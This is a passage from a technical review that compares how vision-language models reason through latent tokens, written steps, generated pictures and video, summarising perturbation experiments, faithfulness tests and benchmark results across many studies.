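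If the answer stays the same when the intermediate steps are replaced, this shows only that the model could do without the original steps. A changed answer can also mislead, because a model that has never received a vector of zeros may break down when it gets one, whatever the original vector contained. Steps taken from a different question are a better replacement, because they look normal but contain the wrong information. Average accuracy can hide the effect of a replacement. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers changed.

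Retraining a model without the steps tests whether the steps are worth having, not whether the original model's answer depends on them. A model can depend heavily on steps that another model, trained without them, doesn't need. Xu and colleagues did this kind of retraining when they replaced a model's written reasoning with filler.

### Latents that barely change

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether the latents depend on the input and whether the answer depends on the latents. For the first test, they ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, covering photographs, tables and printed text. They tested Mirage on the spatial planning task it was trained for.

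If latents hold visual content, different pictures should produce different latents. But the latents at a given position had high cosine similarity across questions, even across different kinds of task, and this similarity increased with each step. Latents within a single solution also converged, from the second step in LVR and by the fifth in Monet. The hidden states for written words stayed much more varied.

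High similarity doesn't prove that the latents carry no information. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their second numbers have opposite signs. A later layer could easily read that difference, so the second link matters more.

Li and colleagues replaced every latent token in Monet, for every question, with the same fixed vector. Accuracy on V* went from 82.7% to 83.3%, a difference of one question. It fell from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K and from 46.9% to 46.2% on MME-RealWorld-Lite. They tried four replacements on Mirage, after each of its two training stages (accuracy in %):

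| Latents | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage's own | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| One fixed vector | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Own latents plus noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Noise only | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Values close to zero | 65.0 | 35.5 |

The last figure is weaker evidence of dependence than it appears, because the near-zero vectors made the model repeat itself. Noise with the same average and spread as real latents also contains no information about the maze, yet it lowered the score by less than a point.

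A third experiment tested what Monet's latents contain. Li and colleagues wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the same image regions as the original V* questions, but about different properties of the objects. With the original images, Monet got 23 right. With only its latents, it did worse than models that guessed from the wording of the question. This is weaker evidence than the replacement experiments, because 30 questions is very few and a latent that helps answer a question about an object's colour need not record its material.

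### The same training data in words

Li and colleagues then built CapImagine to test whether words would do better. They took Monet's training data, in which most helper pictures are crops, and had a VLM describe what each picture revealed. They then edited the descriptions to fit the surrounding reasoning. They also removed examples that were ambiguous or had answers that contradicted the picture, which cut the set from 125,000 to 17,000. CapImagine is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on this text.

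CapImagine's lead over Monet is 4.0 points on HR-Bench-8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite in the paper's introduction, but 2.7 and 7.9 in its results table. The 7.9-point lead depends on Li and colleagues' own run of Monet, which scored 46.9%. Monet's developers reported 55.5%, slightly more than CapImagine's 54.8%.

Two control models make the comparison more informative. One is Monet retrained on the 17,000 filtered examples. The other is CapImagine with a single placeholder token instead of each description (accuracy in %):

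| Model | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Monet, filtered data | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 |
| CapImagine, placeholders | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 |
| CapImagine | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 |

The comparison between CapImagine and Monet is clearer evidence against Monet's latents than for reasoning in words. CapImagine beats Monet on the same data by 3 to 6 points, but the version with placeholders, which has neither latents nor descriptions, also beats Monet on all three benchmarks. With descriptions added, the model answers six more questions correctly on V*, does no better on HR-Bench-4K and gains less than a point on HR-Bench-8K. The descriptions helped more with jigsaw puzzles, where accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.7%, and with comparing views of a scene, from 42.9% to 49.6%. Li and colleagues also picked the best version of CapImagine from several points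 in training.

CapImagine's answers depend on the descriptions it writes. Li and colleagues had another language model rewrite these descriptions so that they led to a wrong conclusion, then let CapImagine finish its answer. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 22.5% on V* and from 74.1% to 24.0% on HR-Bench-4K, below the level of random guessing.

This test isn't equivalent to the one on Monet, because misleading text supports a wrong answer, while a fixed vector doesn't support any answer. The results also show that a model can depend heavily on text that adds little to its accuracy. False descriptions lowered CapImagine's score on V* by 63 points, but the placeholder model, which was trained without any descriptions, scored only 3 points lower. CapImagine relies on its text over the image, even though it could have found most of the answers without the text.

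### Four models, and better latents than their own

Monet's latents might fail to affect the answer because they are bad, in which case better ones would help. Viveiros and colleagues tested this on LVR, Monet, LanteRn and ILVR, a system that alternates text with several blocks of latents. They replaced the latents with noise, zeros or the encoded crop of an unrelated picture, or skipped the latent block entirely. Skipping it also removes the extra passes through the model. On V*, the final versions of the four models scored (accuracy in %):

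| Latents | ILVR | LVR | Monet | LanteRn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 63 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| From an unrelated crop | 61 | 81 | 79 | 71 |
| Noise | 60 | 81 | 80 | 70 |
| Zeros | 65 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| None | 46 | 81 | 78 | 71 |

ILVR breaks down without a latent block but works fine with a block of zeros, so the block must be present but its contents hardly matter. On BLINK, LVR scored 76% with zeros and 68% with its own latents.

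Viveiros and colleagues count a model as relying on its latents only if those latents significantly outperform every replacement. None of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark met this standard. The standard is hard to meet on V*, where one of four replacements could easily match the original latents by chance. But the result was the same on 3,000 questions from the Visual CoT dataset, where chance matters much less.

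An earlier version of Monet shows why the choice of replacement matters. On GQA, replacing its latents with noise cut accuracy from 70.2% to 41.7%, and replacing them with zeros cut it to 33.8%, but using latents from an unrelated crop cut it only to 69.8%. The model's own latents beat every replacement by the most, about 5 points, on BabyVision, a set of synthetic visual puzzles. But its accuracy there was only 36.3%, below the 38.5% from always choosing the most common option.

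Viveiros and colleagues then gave the models oracle latents, the vectors they were trained to imitate. On the Visual CoT questions, Monet's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, but replacing the latents with zeros gave 85%. LVR's accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but skipping the latents gave 78%. ILVR gained one point and LanteRn none. So the models ignore good latents as well as bad ones, which Viveiros and colleagues call *latent bypass*.

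### Why models learn to ignore them

A simple explanation is that most helper pictures in the training data are crops of the original image, which the model already has in full. A crop compressed into a few latent vectors adds little information, so training doesn't push the model to rely on those vectors for its answer.

Viveiros and colleagues tested this by retraining LanteRn in three ways. They first used ordinary images with crops as helper pictures. Next, they blacked out the relevant region of the input but left it in the helper picture, so only the latents contained it. Finally, they built a set of rotation puzzles from Tetris-like shapes. Each puzzle shows shape A, a rotated copy B and a new shape C. The question names the rotation in words, and the model picks the correctly rotated C from four options. The helper picture shows C after the rotation. For each data set, they also trained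 a model with pause tokens instead of latents (accuracy in %):

| Latents at test time | Ordinary images | Region blacked out | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| From an unrelated picture | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Pause-token model | 79 | 59 | 34 |

The first column shows latent bypass again. In the other two, replacing the latents has a large effect, so the same architecture can learn to use them when they contain information the image doesn't readily provide.

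The 86% score relied on the helper picture, which shows the rotated shape, so the model only had to match that shape to one of the options. The model had learned to use a picture of the solution but not to generate its own equivalent. When it had to produce its own latents, it scored 33%, slightly below the model with pause tokens and not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The second failure is *latent collapse*, in which a model generates nearly the same latents for different questions. Viveiros and colleagues compared each generated latent block with the oracle latents for all 300 Visual CoT questions in their test. The oracle for the correct question was among the ten closest at most 10% of the time, against 3.3% by chance. The average similarity between latents generated for different questions ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. For the oracles, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, except in Monet,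 where it was 0.96.

The rotation experiment confirms that similarity is a poor measure of content. Its oracle latents had an average similarity of 0.90, yet the model still reached 86% accuracy with them. The generated latents gave low accuracy and did not match the right oracles, which together are better evidence that they lack the necessary information.

Small errors that build up from step to step explain part of the collapse. When Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR six correct latents, the seventh had a similarity of 0.478 to its target, compared with 0.430 when LVR generated all seven. But even the first latent, which has no earlier errors to build on, reached only 0.484. The loss function may be another cause, since training on squared distance pushes predictions towards an average of the possible targets, and that average is much the same for every question.

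Text-only models show a similar split between kinds of problem. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) could shorten or delete latent tokens on logic problems without reducing accuracy, but the tokens mattered more in mathematics. This fits Coconut's results, where a model without latents did almost as well on ProsQA but clearly worse on arithmetic.

### Attempts to make latents matter

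Four projects from 2026 try to close the direct route from image to answer, or to make the route through the latents more attractive.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, agree that models ignore their latents but think the latents are often good. As they trained a latent model, its latents came to resemble the relevant image regions more closely, while its accuracy fluctuated. When they inserted latents from successive stages of training into the original, untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that model's accuracy rose steadily with later latents. The training had apparently improved the latents while teaching the model to answer without them.

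Their solution leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts four latent vectors separately for each question, at test time. Five rounds of adjustment pull each vector towards image patches that the question attends to and push it away from irrelevant ones. Fifteen more rounds try small random changes and favour those that make the model's predictions more certain from one latent to the next. If $\mathcal E^{(k)}$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction at the $k$-th of $K$ latents, the reward is

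$$R=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max\left(0,\ \mathcal E^{(k)}-\mathcal E^{(k+1)}\right)$$

Entropies of 2.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0 would give $(0.5+0+0.6)/3\approx0.37$. The procedure never uses the correct answer. It raised accuracy from 68.7% to 73.0% on MMVP and from 65.4% to 67.3% on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false perceptions. The table shows how far accuracy moved, in points, when Zhang and colleagues tampered with the latents:

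| Change to the latents | LVR, MMVP | Adjusted latents, MMVP | LVR, HallusionBench | Adjusted latents, HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | +0.3 | −4.3 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| Strong noise added | −0.3 | −5.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Taken from another question | −0.3 | −7.0 | +0.4 | −5.3 |

The first row is weak evidence about the new method, because the weights never changed and removing the latents restores the original model and its score. The last row is much better evidence. Latents from another question push accuracy below that of the original model, so the answers do depend on what the latents contain. However, an outside search finds the latents by steering them towards patches already in the image, so the method is closer to directing attention than to imagining something new.

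*CrystaL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the image unreliable during training. The model processes each question twice, once with the intact image and once with a damaged version, usually a blurred one. The system copies the latents from the first run into the second at every layer, so the model has to answer from the damaged image and the copied latents. Training pushes its predictions and its attention to the latents closer to those of the first run.

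This resembles Viveiros and colleagues' use of blacked-out images, and it should teach a model to use its latents when the image is unclear. At test time, though, the image is sharp, so the model can again answer directly from it. CrystaL beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.2 points on V* and 2.7 on the two-dimensional part of CVBench, a test of spatial perception. The experiments in the paper's main text vary the training but don't replace the trained model's latents, so they don't show whether it uses them on sharp images.

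Latent Utility Training comes closer to building the replacement test into training. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LUT*, first train a teacher in which neither the question nor the answer can attend to the image. Only the latents can, so everything the teacher knows about the picture must pass through them. To pick good examples for a student, they compare the teacher's latents $Z^T$ with random vectors $Z^R$ of the same length:

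$$\Delta=S(Z^T)-S(Z^R)$$

Here $S$ is the average log-probability that the original, untrained model gives to the words of the correct answer. If it gives a one-word answer a probability of 0.6 with the teacher's latents and 0.5 with random vectors, then $\Delta=\ln(0.6/0.5)\approx0.18$. Only 76.1% of the teacher's latents had a $\Delta$ above zero. For the rest, random vectors were at least as helpful, even though the teacher had no other source of visual information. The teacher's latents may sometimes be in a form that only the teacher can use.

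The student learns to match the teacher's hidden states, but it has normal access to the image, so it could learn to bypass its latents. After reinforcement learning, the student averaged 70.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.9% for a model trained on the same questions without latents. Kang and colleagues do not report a replacement test on the finished student.

The fourth project, *Scaffolding Minds* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changes the targets. In systems such as LVR and LanteRn, the oracle latents come from a general-purpose vision encoder that wasn't trained to help with reasoning. *Scaffolding Minds* trains a separate encoder to turn the helper picture into four vectors that lead a frozen VLM to the right answer. The VLM then learns to predict those vectors from the question and the original image, producing all four in one pass without feeding each one back as input.

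The main test is FrozenLake, in which a model must plan a path across a grid without falling into holes. The helper picture is a heatmap that scores every square, so it contains the results of planning. A model trained to match ordinary encoder features averaged 57.8%, and one trained to match the learned targets averaged 72.0%. Reinforcement learning that samples different latents and rewards the ones that lead to correct paths raised this to 75.0%. Monet's method, which doesn't sample different latents, reached 72.9% from the same starting point.

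A 14-point difference between two kinds of target is hard to explain if the latents have no effect. The effect could still be indirect, because learning to predict a heatmap also changes the weights that the VLM uses to read the grid. Swapping in the latents from a different grid would distinguish the two explanations. If the model uses its latents to plan, it should output a path that suits the other grid.

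### Cutting and corrupting written steps

Before latent visual reasoning existed, Anthropic researchers developed the standard tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) had a model write a solution, then cut the solution off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest of the solution probably didn't determine it. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.

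How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied greatly between tasks. On three of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, writing out reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed more than 60% of answers. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones, probably because they could answer more of the questions in a single pass. Problems with a long chain of dependent steps should force a model to use its written reasoning, as the theory of serial depth also predicts.

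These tests are harder to interpret for current reasoning models, which have learned in training to check their work. Such a model may notice an inserted error two sentences later and still reach the right answer. The answer would then seem not to depend on the text, even though the model used the text to make the correction.

Inserted sentences are also often unlike anything the model would have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore had the model rewrite a step many times and compared the answers that followed. It found that sentences written by someone else had smaller and less stable effects than the model's own, so tests that insert errors may underestimate how much a model depends on its reasoning.

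Rewriting the descriptions in the CapImagine experiment was a multimodal version of the inserted-error test, and it had a very large effect. One reason may be that CapImagine writes short solutions and has little opportunity to correct itself. Another may be that the false text described the image, and the model no longer checked the image itself. *Mental Imagery That Matters* found the same contrast between text and latents within individual systems.

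### Whether attention weights explain an answer

The equivalent test for attention is to change the weights and keep everything else the same. Jain and Wallace did this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using recurrent networks that classified texts. Shuffling the attention weights over the words often made little difference to the output. For many texts, they could also construct a very different set of weights that produced almost the same prediction, so neither set can be treated as the explanation for it.

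Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had constructed their alternative weights separately for each text, and that no trained model had produced them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce alternative weights, keeping the predictions the same was harder. They also gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this network more than the alternative ones did, so they contained information about which words mattered. On some of the datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so the shuffling test couldn't have shown anything there.

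This dispute is partly about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted one faithful account of how the model reached its answer, while Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept one plausible account among several. There is also a technical reason for caution, because the vector at each position already contains information from other positions by the time a network applies its last attention weights. In a transformer this mixing happens in every layer, so a large weight on one image patch may retrieve information that came from another patch.

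An attention weight also doesn't measure the length of the vector it multiplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the weight times the vector's length. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2.

Latent reasoning models provide a clear recent example of attention without influence. Viveiros and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to a latent block from the words right after it. In Monet, this was 1.9% with the model's own latents and 7.1% when zeros replaced them. In LanteRn, it was 0.5% and 2.2%. Both models attended more to the zeros than to their own latents, and their accuracy was about the same either way.

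The attention maps in the repair papers therefore need support from other tests. Zhang and colleagues show maps in which their adjusted latents attract more attention than the image does, but their test with swapped latents is better evidence. Kang and colleagues found that the latent step that LUT's answer attends to most focuses on the right part of the image. That step's attention was about 11 times as dense inside the labelled box as outside it, compared with 0.8 times for the step the answer attends to least. They used these weights to decide which steps reinforcement learning should change most. Reversing that order lowered the average score from 70.0% to 69.1%, and this small drop suggests that the weights carry some useful information.

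Steering attention, as Gandikota and Bau did with the gaze heads, gives more direct evidence than reading it.

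## Which medium gives better answers on which tasks

When an answer depends on intermediate steps, bad steps make the answer worse, as the false descriptions in the CapImagine experiment did. A medium can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it. Scores from different systems are weak evidence of a medium's effect, because the systems also differ in underlying model, training data and amount of computation. The most useful studies keep the model and questions the same and change only the form of the steps.

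### Where writing out the steps helps

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, ran a simple comparison of this kind. They had 14 VLMs answer questions either directly or after reasoning in words. The questions covered six kinds of perception task and six kinds of reasoning task, with one to three data sets for each. These are the clearest average effects of text CoT:

| Task | Change in score (%) |
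|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating an object in the image | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

On logic and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to do better with written reasoning, while smaller ones often did worse. When given several images, the models described each one in writing and then relied on those descriptions to compare them. Locating an object doesn't involve such a sequence of steps, and Jin and colleagues suggest that adding written steps is unnecessary and may distract the model.

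Even where text CoT helps, models still do worse on the visual parts of a problem. Jin and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, and models scored about 20 points lower on those that required the image than on those that didn't. The researchers also divided written solutions into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark expressions of doubt. Doubts about the reasoning peaked around the middle, while doubts about what the image showed became steadily rarer.

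These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer results are more mixed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares 12 open VLMs, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the effect ranged from a gain of 13.9 points on a colour-counting task to a loss of 8.9 on a task about volume. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a test of visual abstraction, thinking helped every model at every level of difficulty, and open models scored close to chance without it.

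A thinking mode also differs from a prompt because it comes from training. Jin and colleagues found that five open reasoning models scored only slightly higher overall than the models they were built from, perhaps because their training concentrated on mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved on many kinds of reasoning, with a 24.7% gain on algorithmic puzzles.

### Asking for a picture without training

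*Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a VLM answers better when it can request a picture. The VLM reads the question and writes a one- or two-sentence hint describing a picture that would make the question easier. An image generator draws this picture, called the *helper*, from the hint and the input images. The VLM then answers with the original images, the hint and the helper in its context.

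They paired three open VLMs with four generators each, and Gemini 3.0 Flash with Nano Banana, which makes 13 pairs. They did not train any of these models to draw as part of their reasoning. The table averages the change in accuracy over the 13 pairs, compared with the same VLM answering directly:

| Task | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Whether an object would fit somewhere (RoboSpatial-Compatibility) | +13.1 |
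| Visual logic (VisuLogic) | −0.8 |
| Abstract puzzles (VisualPuzzles) | −1.3 |
| Charts (ChartQAPro) | −2.4 |
| Spatial reasoning (SAT) | −3.2 |
| How objects are arranged (RoboSpatial-Configuration) | −4.1 |
| Scenes a robot might face (ERQA) | −4.3 |
| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | −5.3 |
| Reasoning across text and images (Rover-TG) | −7.2 |
| Small objects in large photographs (V*) | −21.0 |

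Accuracy fell in 106 of the 130 combinations of pair and task, by 3.7 points on average. More than half of this loss comes from V*, and without that task the average loss would be 1.7 points. A stronger VLM didn't help. Gemini had the highest direct score on eight of the ten tasks but lost the most, 6.9 points on average.

The large loss on V* occurs because an image generator repaints the whole scene and can change the small object that the question is about. In one example, a small blue stool became a large white one.

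Answers improved only on questions about whether an object would fit in a given place. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because drawing the object there shows exactly the situation the question describes. In 12 of the 13 pairs, answers got worse on the same benchmark's questions about how things are currently arranged, which fits this explanation.

### Holding the hint fixed

The comparison above changes two things, because the VLM both writes a hint and receives a picture. To separate them, Yu and colleagues reran Qwen3-VL-8B with the generator FLUX.1-Kontext. They kept the hint and the final instruction the same and changed only the added picture (accuracy in %):

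| Added picture | V* | Whether an object would fit | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 59.0 | 39.9 |
| Second copy of the original | 58.6 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
| Generated helper | 49.7 | 61.0 | 39.8 |

On V*, the helper lowered accuracy by 10.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.8). It still lowered accuracy by about 10 points when the VLM was asked to write hints that preserve important details. Writing a hint may also reduce accuracy. The same VLM scored 81.6% on V* when it answered directly, though differences between the runs could explain part of the gap between answering with and without a hint.

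The control also weakens the one positive result. In the main experiment, this pair gained 8.9 points on the question of whether an object would fit. With the hint fixed, the helper added only 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from −5.7 to +8.6. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from writing the hint rather than from the drawing.

For 43 of the V* questions, the hint was to crop or zoom. Yu and colleagues had the VLM mark the region and then cut it out of the original photograph. Accuracy was 72.09% with the real crop and 51.16% with a generated version of it, a difference of nine questions. The real crop yielded only one more correct answer than the hint alone, so this is strong evidence against redrawing a detail but very weak evidence for cropping. Attention-guided cropping provides better evidence for crops, since it raised LLaVA-1.5's score on V* by 20 points.

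Yu and colleagues also examined 10 to 20 wrong answers from each of several benchmarks. They attributed 66% of these errors to the hint, 28% to the image and 6% to the final inference. With charts and V*, the hint was often right but the generator lost the detail. In spatial tasks, puzzles and mathematics, the hint often specified a generic crop or zoom that left out the information the VLM needed. The model would have got some of these answers wrong even without a picture.

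A correct reference picture improved Qwen3-VL-8B's scores slightly, while a helper the model had requested lowered them. On mazes, the model scored 44.7% when it answered directly, 40.0% with the helper and 49.8% with the picture. On jigsaws, it scored 47.3%, 46.2% and 49.8% respectively, and 48.0% with a fixed instruction written for that task.

More computation didn't reliably help either. With thinking mode on, the helper still lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks that Yu and colleagues tried. Editing the helper ten times in a row left accuracy on charts and MathVista lower than at the start. Accuracy on ERQA rose from 42.5% to 45.5%, a gain of 12 questions out of 400, but it fluctuated along the way. When the two Qwen3-VL models could choose whether to request a picture, they requested one for only 2 to 12% of questions, and their accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of what they scored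 when answering directly.

### Puzzles that should favour pictures

Many of those questions don't call for a drawing. Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, designed five kinds of puzzle that should:

- choosing the pieces that exactly fill an outline (Form Board)
- turning hinged shapes until they form an outline (Hinge Folding)
- finding the pattern of holes after unfolding a punched sheet (Paper Fold)
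- moving cars to let a red one out of a car park (Rush Hour)
- restoring a photograph cut into sliding tiles (Sliding Puzzle)

Most of the shapes are irregular and the cars stand at odd angles, so a short list of grid coordinates can't describe the puzzle. A program generates 30 puzzles at each of five levels, which require one to five steps, and draws the correct picture for every step.

Zeller and colleagues compared models that write only text, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with models that can draw between lines of text, such as Gemini 3 Pro Image. The versions that drew often did worse than their text-only counterparts. At the hardest level, neither group beat chance on any task. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher on the benchmark.

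They used Rush Hour to compare all the mediums. The video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 never exceeded chance, even under lenient scoring, and a single Veo clip cost $3.20. For latent tokens, they trained Mirage and a similar method, Latent Sketchpad, on 1,000 puzzles. They also trained each method's base model on the same puzzles with written steps only (accuracy in %):

| Steps needed | Mirage | Same training, text only | Latent Sketchpad | Same training, text only |
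|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each level has 30 puzzles, so one puzzle is worth 3.3 points and the differences for Mirage are small. But the latent versions gained no consistent advantage, even though they had extra training and had been shown pictures of the solutions.

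Words were good enough for the planning. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the Rush Hour picture with numbers giving each car's position, size and direction, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as five human volunteers who saw the picture. When Gemini 3 worked from the picture, it only matched people who had 5 to 10 seconds to answer. Its main difficulty was reading the cars' positions from the image.

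### Supplying correct pictures

To test whether a model that draws badly can still reason well from good drawings, Zeller and colleagues replaced the models' own pictures with correct ones. This helped most on Form Board, where Gemini's image models far exceeded both chance and their text-only counterparts. The correct pictures for that task nearly reveal the answer, because they show the right pieces going into place one by one. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, correct pictures only brought the drawing models level with the text-only ones. On the remaining tasks, they didn't reliably raise the models above chance.

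GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which can't draw, gained considerably more from the same pictures. This suggests that the drawing models are particularly weak at using pictures as evidence for their next move. In Rush Hour, Zeller and colleagues extracted moves from both the drawing models' words and their pictures. They found that even at the easiest level, about half of the solved puzzles were solved in only one of the two forms.

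Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning*, report larger benefits from correct pictures. Their benchmark, MIRA, has 546 problems that people would normally solve by sketching, such as tracking a die as it rolls across a board. The models answered directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in words with hand-made pictures of the intermediate steps. These are the averages for 15 commercial models in late 2025 (accuracy in %):

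| Problems | Direct answer | Text CoT | Text CoT with correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20.6 | 20.7 | 40.0 |
| Geometry | 12.1 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| Cause and effect | 15.1 | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Puzzles | 9.5 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| All | 13.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |

GPT-5 scored highest with pictures, at 25.9%, up from 16.5% when it answered directly. Pictures helped by far the most in physics. Models got about nine in ten of the puzzles wrong even when given correct pictures.

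The comparison gives pictures an advantage because they contain correct intermediate results and the written condition doesn't. In one problem, the model has to draw the tightest boundary around each of two sets of points and count the red points where the areas overlap. The picture already shows both boundaries. Zhou and colleagues also tried written instructions tailored to each task, which added 1.4 points for most of the commercial models, but these described a method without giving its results. The experiment shows that models can use some correct pictures, but it doesn't show that a picture works better than a sentence containing the same facts.

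In *Gen-VCoT* (Zhou, Ling and Dai, 2026), Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy was higher with a written description of a scene than with extra pictures of it. The test used 80 simple questions about computer-generated scenes, modelled on the CLEVR benchmark. Accuracy was 85.0% with the image alone and 91.2% with a written list of each object's colour, shape, size, material and position. Other trials added two pictures of each scene, one with every object in its own colour and one with colours for distance. The paper reports accuracy with these pictures as 70.0% in one table and 62.5% in another.

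The list of descriptions may have contained the answers. *Gen-VCoT* doesn't explain where the descriptions came from, and the model didn't have to produce them. If they came from the program that built the scenes, the model could answer a question such as whether there is a red object by reading the list. Only one of the 80 questions was about spatial relations, where pictures should help most, and the model got it wrong with and without the extra pictures. In a separate test of 19 questions about a more complex scene, the pictures raised the number of right answers from 13 to 15. *Gen-VCoT* is therefore reasonable evidence that unnecessary pictures can distract a model, but it doesn't show whether words or pictures are the better medium.

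### Where video works

Guo and colleagues designed the MME-CoF benchmark to test video models on 12 categories of problem. They generated six clips for each prompt and judged both the result and the motion. Veo 3 could find and follow large, distinct objects but lost small ones in cluttered scenes. It could trace a short path with few branches but not a long one with many, and it handled simple layouts better than changes of viewpoint.

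Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-CoF-Pro*, extended the benchmark to 303 problems in 16 categories. People checked a list of $N$ necessary steps for each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which steps $s_i$ appeared in the clip:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[s_i\text{ is completed}]$$

Veo 3.1 had the highest average score of seven models, at 56%, followed by Sora 2 at 50%. A clip that completes three of four steps scores 75% even if its final answer is wrong, so these scores aren't comparable with accuracy. Veo scored 81.7% on robot manipulation and 51.7% on counting, which is consistent with video training data being full of movement.

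Qi and colleagues also gave the models hints. Describing the key steps in words raised Veo's score on visual details from 61.5% to 80.1%, but across the models, written hints often led to inconsistent clips and invented events. Boxes and arrows on the input image helped with clearly structured spatial tasks, though the models sometimes treated the marks as objects in the scene.

Neither version of MME-CoF tests a comparable model that reasons in words. The comparison of trained generators in *VBVR-Pro* is more informative. In that comparison, video did best on new puzzles about moving and rotating.

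### Why trained picture steps did better

BAGEL's results differ between the two studies. In the world-model study, after training on paper folding and cube stacks, it did better on those tasks with pictures than with written states. In Yu and colleagues' tests, without such training, generating a picture lowered its accuracy on eight of ten tasks, including a drop of 19.4 points on V*. The tasks differ, so training may not explain the whole contrast. But training on worked solutions teaches a model what to draw and how to draw it, and most of the failures in Yu and colleagues' sample began at one of those two steps. Singhi and colleagues' system improved results without training by using a drawing strategy they wrote for each task, and much of the gain disappeared when they removed the strategies.

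Errors also add up when each picture builds on the last, as they did in Zeller and colleagues' puzzles, where cars appeared and disappeared between steps. If each picture had a 75% chance of being right, the rate in Singhi and colleagues' sample, five in a row would all be right only 24% of the time. Using an image generator to add a single arrow or solid line is therefore much safer than using it to redraw a puzzle many times.

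Generated pictures have helped when they show something the model needs but the input lacks, such as a folded sheet after unfolding or the far side of a stack of cubes. They have hurt most when the answer depends on a detail that the input already shows and the generator may alter. Cropping the input avoids this because it keeps the original pixels.

How much pictures help also depends on what information the text version has. In the world-model study, three of the five wins for pictures were over a model that didn't write down the state. MIRA supplied correct results with the pictures but not with the words. Zeller and colleagues' numerical version of Rush Hour shows how effective text can be when it gives accurate positions, although a model working from a photograph would have to produce those positions itself.

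### Tasks and mediums

For each task, the table compares models that use each medium with similar models that answer without it. "Thin" marks results that come from a single study or very few questions, or that lack a good control. A dash means controlled evidence is scarce or missing. Crops count as pictures, even when attention selects the region. Recurrent depth has no column because the experiments on it used text-only models.

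| Task | Words | Latent tokens | Pictures and video | Directed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Help | Help with arithmetic, less than words (thin: small text-only models) | Generated pictures hurt without training; correct ones help in physics | Helps when added to words (thin) |
| Charts and documents | Help (thin) | — | Crops help a little; generated pictures don't help | — |
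| Small details in photographs | Mixed; training to describe a zoom helps | Little or no gain over the same training without them | Crops help; generated pictures hurt | Small gains (thin) |
| Counting | Mixed | — | Help slightly when something hides the objects (thin) | — |
| Locating objects | Hurt in older models | Help (thin) | — | — |
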